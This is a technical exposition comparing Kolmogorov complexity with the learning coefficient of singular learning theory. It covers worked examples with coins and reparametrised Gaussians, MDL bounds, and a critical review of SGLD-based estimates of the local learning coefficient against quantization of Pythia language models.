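Bushnaq's bounds apply to an exact Bayesian learner, and the theorems of Shaw and colleagues and of Musat apply to the best possible solution. Gradient descent may not behave like that learner or find that solution. Shaw and colleagues test gradient descent on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They train small transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and test them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They train one model only to fit the data and two others to minimise a description length with a Gaussian mixture prior. One of these two starts from random weights and the other from weights they built with a compiler.

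| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three models classify the training strings perfectly. The constructed solution has by far the shortest description and is the only one that works on longer strings, but training from random weights produces a description more than 3,000 times as long. In a simpler experiment, the researchers found that the learned prior had collapsed into a single peak, which lengthens the description of the weights. These experiments used small models on simple tasks, and other training methods might do better. They do show that an objective can favour a short program that the optimiser fails to find.

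Small departures from exact Bayesian prediction can also weaken the error bounds considerably. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) compares an ideal predictor with a network that approximates it. If the ideal predictor gives the true environment a prior weight of w, its total error is of order log(1/w). For the network, with an approximation error of η, the worst-case bound is of order

log(1/w) + η/w.

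For an environment with w = 2⁻²⁰, the logarithm is 20 bits, but 1/w is about a million. Ignoring constant factors, η must be below about 0.00002 for the second term to stay under 20 bits. Each additional bit of program length halves w, which doubles the second term.

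## Constructed examples in which the measures disagree

The bounds that connect program length to the learning coefficient λ hold in one direction, for particular machines and networks. In small statistical models, one can calculate both quantities and see how much they differ when these bounds do not apply.

### Coins with the same learning coefficient

A model of coin flips has one parameter, the probability θ of heads (the bias), with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Suppose one coin is fair, a second has a bias of 1/π, about 0.318, and a third has a bias close to 0.318 whose binary digits are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than b bits can print the first b of them. The error grows quadratically as θ moves away from each bias, so λ is 1/2 for all three coins. Short programs can compute 1/2 and 1/π to any precision, but no finite program can do this for the third bias,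 so its Kolmogorov complexity is infinite.

The table shows how many more bits, on average, the Bayesian mixture uses than a code based on the coin's true bias. It also includes a coin that always lands tails.

| Bias | K | λ | Excess at n = 10⁶ | Excess at n = 10¹² | Excess of a universal machine's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | small | 1/2 | 8.9 | 18.9 | bounded |
| 1/π | small | 1/2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | bounded |
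| incompressible | infinite | 1/2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | about ½ log₂ n |
| 0 | small | 1 | 19.9 | 39.9 | bounded |

The last column follows from results on shortest programs stated in Dębowski (2009), *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution*. If a computable distribution P generates the data, the shortest program for the first n outcomes exceeds −log₂ P by at most K(P) + K(n) plus a constant. The K(n) term is needed only to specify where the string ends. Without it, the excess for the fair coin stays below a fixed number of bits for every n. The excess for the incompressible bias has no such bound. Dębowski shows that, for almost every parameter value under the prior, the shortest program eventually becomes longer than the mixture's code length, so its excess also includes the ½ log₂ n term. He also reports a proof that, for coins and similar families, this holds for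 algorithmically random parameters but not for computable ones.

This is because a fixed program can generate the binary digits of 1/2 or 1/π, but for the incompressible bias the sender has to list as many digits as the tosses determine. A million tosses determine the bias to within about 0.001, or ten binary digits, and 10¹² tosses determine twenty digits.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2000) describes the same contrast in terms of the number of heads. A sender who knows nothing about the coin can send this count and then specify which sequence with that count occurred. For a million tosses, the count takes 19.9 bits. A sender who knows the coin is fair expects a count within a thousand or so of 500,000 and needs 11.0 bits on average to send the count. The difference is the 8.9 bits in the table.

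The coin that always lands tails perhaps has the simplest description, but its λ is twice that of the other coins. Near θ = 0 the error is −log(1 − θ), which is close to θ rather than θ², so the biases with error below ε fill an interval of length about ε instead of √ε. Jeffreys' prior, which Grünwald and Roos give for coins as proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2), puts more weight near 0. It lowers λ for this coin to 1/2 and the excess at a million tosses to 10.8 bits.

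For one coin, these differences are too small to matter much. The bounded excess of the universal code includes a machine-dependent constant that could well be larger than 9 bits. A bias with 50 random binary digits is computable, so its excess also levels off, but only after about 2¹⁰⁰ tosses.

As the number of parameters grows, the gap soon exceeds any plausible constant. Suppose each data point consists of one toss of each of 1,000 coins, so that λ = 500. If all the coins are fair, the mixture uses about 8,900 extra bits on a million data points. If their biases come from successive blocks of the digits of π, it uses about 9,400, the same as for 1,000 unrelated random biases. A universal code needs only a short program for the fair coins or the biases taken from π, but it needs thousands of bits for the unrelated biases.

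### The exceptions to Rissanen's lower bound

Rissanen's lower bound of about (d/2) log n allows exceptions for a set of true parameters whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. The fair coin shows why these exceptions are necessary. A code designed for a bias of exactly 1/2 has no excess length if the coin is fair. At a million tosses, it is shorter than the mixture code for any bias within 0.0018 of 1/2, but at 10¹² tosses only for biases within 0.0000026. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, therefore claim that their codes are the shortest possible for almost all typical strings from almost all models in the class. They look for the best code relative to a given list of models, not the best among all computable distributions.

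Statisticians found the same exceptions in estimation theory. Joseph Hodges constructed an estimator that, for a coin tossed n times, gives exactly 1/2 whenever the observed share of heads is within n^(−1/4) of 1/2, and otherwise gives the observed share. When n is large, the estimate for a fair coin is almost always exactly right, so the estimator is called "superefficient" at 1/2. But it does worse for coins that are nearly fair. If the probability of heads is 0.51, the estimator will still give 1/2 after a million tosses, and its error of 0.01 is twenty times the usual one.

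Lucien Le Cam announced in 1952 that the points of superefficiency have zero volume. Vovk (2009), in *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, sharpens this result for models with one real parameter that meet a mild regularity condition, showing that a computable estimator can be superefficient only at computable parameter values. There are only countably many such values, because each needs its own program. Vitányi and Li similarly identify the exceptional set of zero volume for MDL as the individually nonrandom elements, which have some regularity that a program could exploit.

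These exceptions include every bias that a finite rule can specify, but a smooth prior gives all of them together a probability of zero. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* instead considers a learner whose possible biases form a countable set, such as the computable numbers between 0 and 1. Each bias has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its description length. The true bias then has a positive prior probability, and a mixture with these weights never uses more excess bits than the true bias's description length. The prior probability near the true bias also never falls below that bias's weight, so the exponent λ would be 0.

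The Solomonoff prior includes a program for each computable bias and, for incompressible biases, a program for the uniform mixture over all biases. So the disagreement about the fair coin comes from the prior. Even a much cruder prior would remove it, such as one that puts half its probability on exactly 1/2 and spreads the rest uniformly. Its code is at most one bit longer than a code that knows the coin is fair, and for any other coin it is at most one bit longer than the code from the uniform prior.

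### When ordinary codes match shortest programs

Vitányi and Li give general conditions for agreement. They define an ideal form of MDL that selects the hypothesis H with the smallest K(H) + K(D|H), where D is the data and K(D|H) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when given H. An ordinary two-part code uses the lengths −log P(H) and −log P(D|H) instead. Their Fundamental Inequality states that

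K(D|H) + K(H) − α ≤ −log P(D|H) − log P(H) ≤ K(D|H) + K(H),

provided that the data are random relative to the hypothesis and the hypothesis is random relative to the prior. "Random" here means typical in the sense that no computable test singles the object out. The gap α is the combined length of programs for the prior and for the distribution that H defines.

The fair coin violates the condition on the hypothesis. Vitányi and Li use a similar example, in which the hypotheses are all strings of n bits, with equal prior probabilities. The string of n zeros takes n bits to encode under this prior, but a program of at most about log n bits can produce it. A bias of 1/2 on a fine grid of possible biases is atypical in the same way, because the code gives it a codeword as long as those of its patternless neighbours.

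The condition on the data can also fail. If a fair coin lands heads a million times in a row, the ordinary code for a fair coin uses a million bits to encode the sequence, but a program of about 29 bits plus a constant can print it. Ideal MDL then selects the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, even though the fair-coin hypothesis is true and Bayes' rule with a suitable prior would select it.

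When both conditions hold, the agreement is close only to the extent that α is small. If a bias is patternless and stated to ten digits, the program for its distribution might itself take ten bits or more. The inequality is then too loose to resolve a disagreement about ten bits, although Dębowski's result on random parameters does resolve it.

### One set of distributions with many learning coefficients

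Conversely, λ can change while K stays fixed. One example starts with the normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean θ between −1 and 1, and replaces θ with w^k, where k is an odd whole number and w also runs from −1 to 1. Since k is odd, each mean still corresponds to exactly one parameter value. The model contains the same distributions as before, and each has the same K.

If the true mean is 0, the error changes from θ²/2 to w^(2k)/2, and the single-parameter formula in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gives λ = 1/(2k). At every other true mean in the interior, λ remains 1/2. The table shows the number of bits needed to single out the means within 1/√n of zero. For large n, the last column shows how many more bits are needed than with k = 1 to get the same precision around a true mean of 1/2.

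| k | λ at θ = 0 | Bits at n = 10⁶ | Bits at n = 10¹² | Additional bits at θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 1/202 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

The substitution amounts to a change of prior. A uniform prior on w gives the mean θ a prior density of

(1/2k) |θ|^(1/k − 1),

which has an infinite spike at 0 when k is greater than 1. With k = 3, a tenth of the prior lies within 0.001 of zero, compared with a thousandth when k = 1. The spike draws its weight from elsewhere, so means further than about 0.19 from zero get longer codes. As k grows, the prior comes closer and closer to putting all its weight on zero.

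Setting θ = a + w³, with a suitable range for w, moves the spike from 0 to a, which could be an incompressible number. The mean a then has a λ of 1/6, and the mean 0 has a λ of 1/2. One objection is that the model itself now contains a, which takes as many bits to describe as the precision requires. Those bits count toward program length but not toward λ.

Switching to a new universal machine changes K by at most a constant, but this shift in λ changes the coefficient of log n. For k = 3, the difference between the two codes at θ = 0 is about ⅓ log₂ n, which no constant bounds. The mixture over w has no component that behaves like the mixture over θ, so there is no equivalent of the compiler in the invariance theorem.

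The difference grows slowly, though. For one parameter, it is 6.6 bits at a million data points and would not reach 1,000 bits until there were about 2³⁰⁰⁰ data points. A compiler could easily be longer than 1,000 bits. But with a thousand such parameters, the difference is about 6,600 bits at a million data points.

Reusing weights can cause a similar change. Suppose one linear network multiplies its input by the same weight w three times, so θ = w³, and another multiplies it by three separate weights, so θ = w₁w₂w₃. Both can represent every θ from −1 to 1. If the true θ is 0, the network with the shared weight has a λ of 1/6 and takes 3.3 bits to specify θ to within 0.001. The network with separate weights has a λ of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 3, and takes 5.0 bits. Specifying θ to within 0.000001 takes 6.6 and 13.1 bits, respectively.

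### Changes of coordinates that leave λ unchanged

Lau and colleagues' proof that a change of coordinates does not alter the local form of λ requires the change and its inverse to be smooth. For example, the map θ = w + w³ has a slope between 1 and 4 when w lies between −1 and 1, so it changes a volume by at most a factor of 4, or 2 bits, whatever the tolerance. A constant factor does not affect an exponent, so λ stays at 1/2. The map θ = w³ has a slope of zero at the origin, so its inverse has an infinite slope there and stretches small intervals around zero by a factor that grows without limit as they shrink.

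Even the substitution θ = w³ leaves λ unchanged if the prior is transformed along with the coordinates. A uniform prior on θ becomes a density on w proportional to w². In Watanabe's formula, λ = (h + 1)/(2k), h is the exponent of w in the prior and 2k is its exponent in the error. Here h = 2 and 2k = 6, so λ = 3/6 = 1/2. Watanabe can likewise calculate λ with coordinates that are not smoothly invertible at the singular points, because he keeps the factor by which they distort volumes. In the example, λ changes because the prior is uniform in w instead of θ.

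Adding a parameter that has no effect on the predictions doesn't change λ. DSLT 1 treats such free parameters as the easy case, since one can discard them and count the rest. K doesn't change either if it is defined on the distribution, but a file that lists every parameter gets longer.

### A new input distribution

λ can change even when the model, its parameters and the function all stay the same. For a network with Gaussian noise, the error is the squared difference between its outputs and the true ones, averaged over the distribution of inputs, so λ depends on this distribution.

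As an illustration, take a two-layer linear network with two inputs and one hidden unit,

f(x₁, x₂) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

and the weights a = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The network then returns x₁, which is also the true function. Let x₁ be 1 or −1 with equal probability.

If x₂ is always 0, the error is (ab₁ − 1)²/2. Only one combination of the weights matters, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) at the chosen weights is 1/2. If x₂ is also 1 or −1, independently of x₁, the error becomes

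½[(ab₁ − 1)² + (ab₂)²].

The error now depends on two independent combinations of parameters, ab₁ and ab₂, so the LLC is 1. If x₂ always equals x₁, the error depends only on a(b₁ + b₂), and the LLC is 1/2 again. The shortest program for the function is "return x₁" in all three cases.

The measures still disagree in this example if K is replaced by the length of the shortest program that gives correct answers on the inputs that do occur, because that program is still "return x₁". This length, which can also depend on the data, may be the fairer quantity to compare, because K takes account of inputs that never occur. If x₂ is always 0, the data can't distinguish x₁ from x₁ + 5x₂.

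The LLC also depends on whether rare inputs occur at all, but not on how often. Suppose x₂ is nonzero only once in a million inputs. The LLC is 1, just as when x₂ is never zero, because the frequency affects the constant in the volume law and not the exponent. But a million data points contain only about one example with a nonzero x₂, which hardly constrains b₂, so the weights take about 10 bits to specify instead of the 20 given by λ log₂ n. At 10¹² data points there are about a million such examples, which determine b₂ to within about 0.001. Specifying b₂ then takes roughly 10 bits and the other combination takes 20, for a total of about 30 bits, while the formula gives 40.

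Two researchers who estimate the LLC of the same weights on different data can therefore get different answers without either making a mistake.

### Differences of kind

The table collects what happens to K and λ under the changes considered so far. K refers to the true distribution or function.

| Change | Effect on K | Effect on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Another universal machine | at most a constant | none for ordinary models; can halve λ for noisy codes |
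| Smooth and smoothly invertible change of parameters | none | none |
| θ replaced by w³, with a uniform prior on w | none | from 1/2 to 1/6 at θ = 0 |
| Unused parameter added | none | none |
| Second input starts to vary | none | from 1/2 to 1 in the two-layer example |
| More data from the same source | none | none, but λ log n grows |

K is a whole number, and there are only finitely many programs of each length, so the largest K in a set of objects must eventually rise as the set grows. λ is a positive rational number, and infinitely many truths can share the same value. In the coin model, for example, λ is 1/2 for every bias strictly between 0 and 1. In a model with d parameters, λ is at most d/2 if the truth lies in the interior of the parameter space and the prior density is positive there, however complex the truth is.

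K is uncomputable even for a string given in full. λ is often easy to calculate when the error is a known polynomial in a simple form, but it can also be uncomputable when the true distribution is specified by a program. For example, suppose the model has mean w³, and the true mean is 2^(−s) if a certain program halts after s steps and 0 if it never halts. The true mean is computable, because running the program for b steps gives it to within 2^(−b). But λ is 1/2 if the program halts and 1/6 if it doesn't, so a general method for finding λ would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

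A long enough run can show that λ is 1/2 in this example, but no finite run can confirm that it is 1/6, just as no search can confirm in general that a program is the shortest. The difficulty with λ has little practical effect, because a million data points are too few to distinguish a mean of 2⁻⁵⁰ from zero, and the code length at that sample size is nearly the same for both.

K also places no limit on running time. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key generates the biases of the 1,000 coins. A program that contains the cipher and the key is short, so K is small, and in theory a universal code can exploit this. But finding the key could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, so any coder with realistic resources would have to treat the biases as patternless and would need about 9,400 bits, the same as the mixture. The mixture's λ is 500 whether or not a cipher generated the biases.

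A neural network of fixed size does limit running time. As with Bushnaq's feedforward networks, the model does not contain a function that needs more steps than the network has, even if the function's program is very short. In that case, λ describes only the search for the best approximation.

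## Experiments comparing the learning coefficient with how far language models compress

The proofs that λ is a code length use volumes that no one can compute for a large network. Urdshals and colleagues therefore estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with how coarsely they could round the weights before the model became much worse. The two rose together almost linearly. How far this supports the theory depends on what the estimator measures and on whether the theory predicts a linear relationship.

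### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts from trained weights w* and draws nearby weights w at random, with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L_n(w) is the average loss on n data points. The constant β, called the inverse temperature, determines how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The localisation strength γ determines how strongly it favours weights close to w*. The estimate is

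λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

The volume law explains the formula. If the volume of weights with error below t is proportional to t^λ, the volume with error close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1), and the sampling multiplies this by e^(−nβt). The average error is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. With nβ = 1,000, for example, the average error is 0.0005 when the error function is w² and 0.00025 when it is w⁴. Multiplying these by 1,000 gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

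Any large nβ works in these two cases, but the estimate depends on nβ when the multiplicity is above 1. For example, λ is 1/2 for the error w₁²w₂² with both parameters between −1 and 1, but perfect sampling without localisation would give an estimate of 0.41 at nβ = 10,000 and only 0.31 at nβ = 30. Lau and colleagues follow Watanabe in setting β = 1/log n, for which the average estimate provably approaches λ as n grows.

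The guarantee applies to sampling within a fixed neighbourhood of w*. Lau and colleagues replace the neighbourhood's boundary with the γ term, and they conjecture, without a proof, that the coefficient stays the same under suitable conditions on γ. Without any localisation, the sampler can drift to a region with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate can even become negative. But a large γ makes the estimate too low. If the loss rises like aw²/2 in some direction, that direction contributes

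½ · nβa / (nβa + γ)

instead of ½. It counts in full only if its curvature a is much larger than γ/(nβ).

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, moves the weights slightly against the gradient and towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the method works for large networks.

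The formula also uses the loss at w*, which is misleading if training stopped before it reached a minimum. The variance of the sampled losses gives an alternative estimate. Under the volume law with m = 1, the variance of nβL_n(w) is also λ, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't change this variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tests a variance estimator that corrects for noise in the measured losses. The tests use the errors u² and u²v², with a hidden constant and random noise added to each.

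### Accuracy in deep linear networks

Researchers mainly check the estimator on deep linear networks, because their exact coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the known values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima found by gradient descent. However, they compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient among all the network's optimal parameters. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that this is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the randomly chosen parameter where the estimate was made.

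Hitchcock and Hoogland closed this gap by constructing parameters whose own LLC they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate optimal parameters of networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. Others were more typical optimal parameters, whose LLC is harder to calculate, so these networks had at most about 10,000 weights. The researchers then tested plain SGLD and four other samplers over a range of step sizes.

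Every sampler had an average relative error of about zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size to each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often put pairs of networks in the correct order. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate parameters but was accurate at typical ones, where the two adaptive samplers overestimated it.

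The sampler's bias depends on how degenerate the network is, which complicates studies of training. If a network becomes more or less degenerate as it learns, part of the change in its estimated LLC could come from a change in that bias.

No one has proved that these samplers work. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so for N > 1 its gradient grows faster than the standard convergence theorems allow. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the success of local sampling as an open problem.

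Linear networks also lack some of the degeneracy found in other models. At each of their optimal parameters, the LLC is half the local codimension, which is the number of dimensions in which one can leave the set of optimal parameters. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the LLC. For example, the model with mean w² has a single optimal parameter when the true mean is 0, so its codimension is 1 and the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. An estimator that performs well on linear networks could still fail on this kind of degeneracy, which error correction also produces in noisy Turing machines.

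### Choosing the sampler's settings

The true learning coefficient of a transformer is not known, so it cannot be used to choose the step size. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer transformer, they could therefore compare only stability. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training and failed visibly when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning.

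Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up. They recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding the samples before that point. For difficult cases they advise a γ between 1 and 10, since a stronger pull towards w* can overwhelm the information in the gradient.

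*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measured the effect of γ by estimating the LLC of one trained model many times. The estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ at every step size tested. The researchers concluded that estimated values are hard to compare with theoretical ones, and that estimates can be compared with each other only if they were made with the same settings.

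Researchers don't share a common set of SGLD settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses a γ of 1 or 5 and step sizes that differ by a factor of 300 between experiments, chosen for numerical stability. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrows the range of settings in a more principled way, by matching known coefficients in linear networks. Because SGLD can require delicate tuning, Li and Trapp propose a project in *Posterior Geometry and Variational Inference for Bayesian Complexity in Neural Networks* to replace sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

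### Quantizing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues studied nine models from Pythia, a suite of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The study used checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, from between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps.

For each checkpoint, the researchers estimated the LLC with a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight. They set γ = 300 and nβ = 30 and ran four chains of 100 or 200 steps. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

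They then measured how much quantization the checkpoint could tolerate. Their scheme takes an even number n_q and a maximum size M. It cuts off every weight at −M or M and rounds it to the nearest multiple of

Δ = M / (n_q/2 − 1).

If n_q = 16 and M = 0.7, for example, the spacing Δ is 0.1 and each weight takes one of 15 values from −0.7 to 0.7. A smaller M gives a finer grid but distorts the largest weights, so the researchers searched for the M that gave the quantized model the lowest loss.

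The critical n_q is the smallest value that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. A higher critical n_q means the model is less compressible. The researchers chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend sharply near that point. An increase of 0.5 is a considerable loss of quality, since the quantized model then gives the correct next token about 39% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average.

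In all nine models, the critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC over a range of checkpoints. Straight lines fitted to these ranges accounted for at least 98% of the variance in n_q (R² ≥ 0.98). Other loss tolerances gave curves of similar shape. Urdshals and colleagues describe the result as an independent check that the LLC estimates capture something meaningful in models of this size.

### The predicted number of bits per parameter

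The theoretical prediction comes from comparing the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the region where the loss rises by at most ε. A grid with spacing h divides the d-dimensional parameter space into cells of volume proportional to h^d. If the whole cell containing w* lies in that region, rounding w* to a point in the cell raises the loss by at most ε.

Containment is difficult to check, so Urdshals and colleagues require only that the cell have no more volume than the region:

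h^d ≤ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here λ is the LLC at w*. The number of levels n_q is proportional to 1/h. At the critical spacing the two sides are equal, and taking logarithms gives

bits per parameter = log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A region can have the same volume as a cell but be too narrow to contain it. For the earlier error w₁² on the unit square, the good parameters at ε = 10⁻⁶ form a strip 0.001 wide, and a square cell with the same area is about 32 times as wide. The relation predicts 5 bits per parameter, but a uniform grid needs about 10 for its cells to fit inside the strip.

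Uniform quantization needs about as many levels for the regular error w₁² + w₂², where the relation correctly predicts 10. Halving λ barely changes the required number of levels because uniform quantization uses the same number of bits for every parameter.

The relation also omits constants that matter at the tolerance used in the experiment. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) equals 1, so the prediction is λ/d bits per parameter. Since λ is at most d/2, this is never more than half a bit. The quantization scheme can't go below n_q = 4, which is 2 bits by the same measure. The prediction also depends on the units of the loss. A loss of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits, and using 0.72 for ε lowers the predicted bits per parameter by more than half. The omitted constant c in the volume law would cancel this change.

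The prediction could still hold for trends if the omitted constants stay nearly the same from one checkpoint to the next. It would then imply that log₂ n_q rises linearly with λ.

### A straight line in n_q or in its logarithm

Urdshals and colleagues write that n_q increases linearly with the LLC "as expected" from their relation. But in that relation log₂ n_q is linear in λ, so n_q should grow exponentially. They also summarize their results in terms of compressibility "measured in bits", which would mean log₂ n_q, but their main figure plots n_q. The appendix figures for other models, other tolerances and a cruder form of quantization also plot n_q, and none of the reported fits uses the logarithm.

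An exponential curve can look straight over a short range, so the data may still be consistent with the prediction. The table shows the R² of a straight line fitted to values of n_q that lie exactly on one of two curves, at evenly spaced LLC values. "Exponential" is the predicted law. "Square root" is an alternative in which n_q is proportional to √λ̂.

| Growth of n_q over the fitted range | Exponential | Square root |
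|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| 3 times | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| 5 times | 0.959 | 0.974 |

If n_q grows by a factor of three or less, an R² of 0.98 is therefore compatible with a straight line, an exponential curve and a square root. The fits show a close, increasing relation between the two measurements, but they don't confirm the predicted formula. Plotting the same data with log₂ n_q on the vertical axis would be a better test, especially for models whose n_q changes a lot. Another test would be to vary the tolerance ε. The predicted slope of log₂ n_q is proportional to log₂(1/ε), so it should double when ε falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

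The square root law is a serious alternative because curvature alone could produce it. If the loss is quadratic near w*, rounding the weights to a grid with spacing h raises the loss by about h²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. For a fixed range of weights, the critical n_q is therefore proportional to the square root of that sum. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, the threshold γ/(nβ) is 10, and a direction with a curvature of 1 adds only 0.045 to the estimated LLC instead of 0.5. If most curvatures are far below 10, the estimate is roughly their sum divided by 20. Both measurements would then depend on the sum of the curvatures and not on the exponent in the volume law.

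This explanation is incomplete, however. It implies that the estimate is just 30 times the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.058 is added to every weight. Models with higher estimates should then tolerate less of this noise, but Urdshals and colleagues did not find a simple relation of this kind.

### Factorization, noise and pruning

The experiments with noise are in the paper's appendix, along with tests of several other ways to compress or disturb the models. Urdshals and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the weights. Relative noise is proportional to the size of each weight, and models with higher estimated LLCs mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. Absolute noise has the same standard deviation for every weight, and the pattern was more complicated. The researchers suggest that changes in the size of the weights during training affected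 this result.

Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller matrices. The researchers kept only the largest singular values of matrices in selected layers, and looked for the smallest fraction of the original parameter count that kept the loss increase within 0.5. This fraction mostly rose with the estimated LLC, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the fraction levelled off late in training. The measure is not very informative for the smallest models, because most of their parameters are in the embedding matrices, which the researchers did not factorize.

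For pruning, they removed attention heads at random and retrained the model for 1,000 steps, but the curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC. The cruder quantization, which sets M to the largest weight instead of searching for the best value, still gave a rising relation, but straight lines fitted it less well.

The relation has the same direction for several methods, but it is almost perfectly linear only for quantization with an optimised M. This fits the idea that a checkpoint with a higher estimated LLC holds more information in its weights, but gives less support to a formula with a particular slope.

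### Training time and the size of the estimates

The critical n_q and the estimated LLC both increase during training. As the researchers therefore expected, the curves looked similar when they plotted n_q against the training step instead of against the LLC. Any other quantity that grows smoothly during training, such as the size of the weights, might also correlate strongly with n_q.

Separating the LLC from training time would require models that differ in LLC at the same stage of training or at the same loss. Lau and colleagues produced such differences in ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimated LLCs, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. If the models with lower estimates also tolerated coarser quantization, training time could not explain the agreement between the two measures.

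The choice of checkpoints also favours a good fit. Urdshals and colleagues left out everything after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable. They also dropped the checkpoint at step 90,000 for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters, where their quantization algorithm failed. They fitted lines only to the remaining points in ranges where the relation was linear, and showed the others as transparent. An R² calculated this way measures the fit within the selected range, not how often the relation would hold in a new model.

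The estimates are almost certainly far from the true coefficients, which nobody knows for these models. They are in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of parameters, and the researchers list such values among the method's unsolved problems. The researchers had to use a β other than 1/log n to get stable results. They also used step sizes from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, so estimates for models of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The settings stay the same within each model, and comparing its checkpoints assumes that any bias stays roughly the same too.

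Another difficulty is that the sampler measures how badly the model performs some distance from w*, while λ is defined by what happens as the error approaches zero. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled loss is on average 3.3 above the loss at w*, more than six times the tolerance of 0.5 used for quantization. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

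As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the Pythia comparison. Researchers have continued to use the sampling method for other purposes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), for example, samples from the same localised distribution in Gemma 2 9B, a larger language model, to estimate how the model responds to changes in its training data. This shows the sampler can run on a model of that size, but it doesn't test whether the LLC predicts compressibility.

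### Practical codes and shortest programs

The rounded weights of a quantized network can be sent as the first part of a two-part code. Coarser rounding leaves fewer bits to send, so a relation between LLC estimates and the critical n_q connects those estimates to description length in the MDL sense.

The code is much less efficient than the one in Theorem 1, however. With 31 possible values per weight, the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 34 billion bits. If λ were 300, λ log₂ n would be about 9,000 bits for a billion data points. Either the estimate of λ is much too low, or uniform quantization wastes nearly all its bits, or both. The tolerance is also much looser than in an optimal code. A loss increase of 0.5 adds about 720 million bits to the encoding of a billion tokens, whereas the corresponding increase in Theorem 1 stays bounded.

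A general-purpose compressor can easily remove part of the waste. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) runs quantized weights through one and counts the bits in the resulting file. If 31 levels are available but the rounded weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two levels, an ideal compressor needs about 3.0 bits per weight instead of 5.0. Since n_q doesn't depend on how often each level occurs, two checkpoints with the same n_q can compress to different lengths.

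A sender can also avoid encoding the weights by transmitting the data in parts, as with the Bayesian mixture, and retraining the network after each part. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* cites Blier and Ollivier, who compressed data effectively this way, but notes that the total code length doesn't show how many of the bits belong to the model. Comparing the growth of this total with λ log n would test the link to description length more directly than quantization does.

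Neither kind of code searches for the shortest program. Quantization keeps the architecture fixed and rounds each weight separately, so it can't exploit a short rule that generates all the weights. Lau and colleagues give an example in which the LLC and Kolmogorov complexity rank two functions in opposite orders. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

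where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 for the identity function at w = 1 and 1/16 for the lookup table at w = 0.

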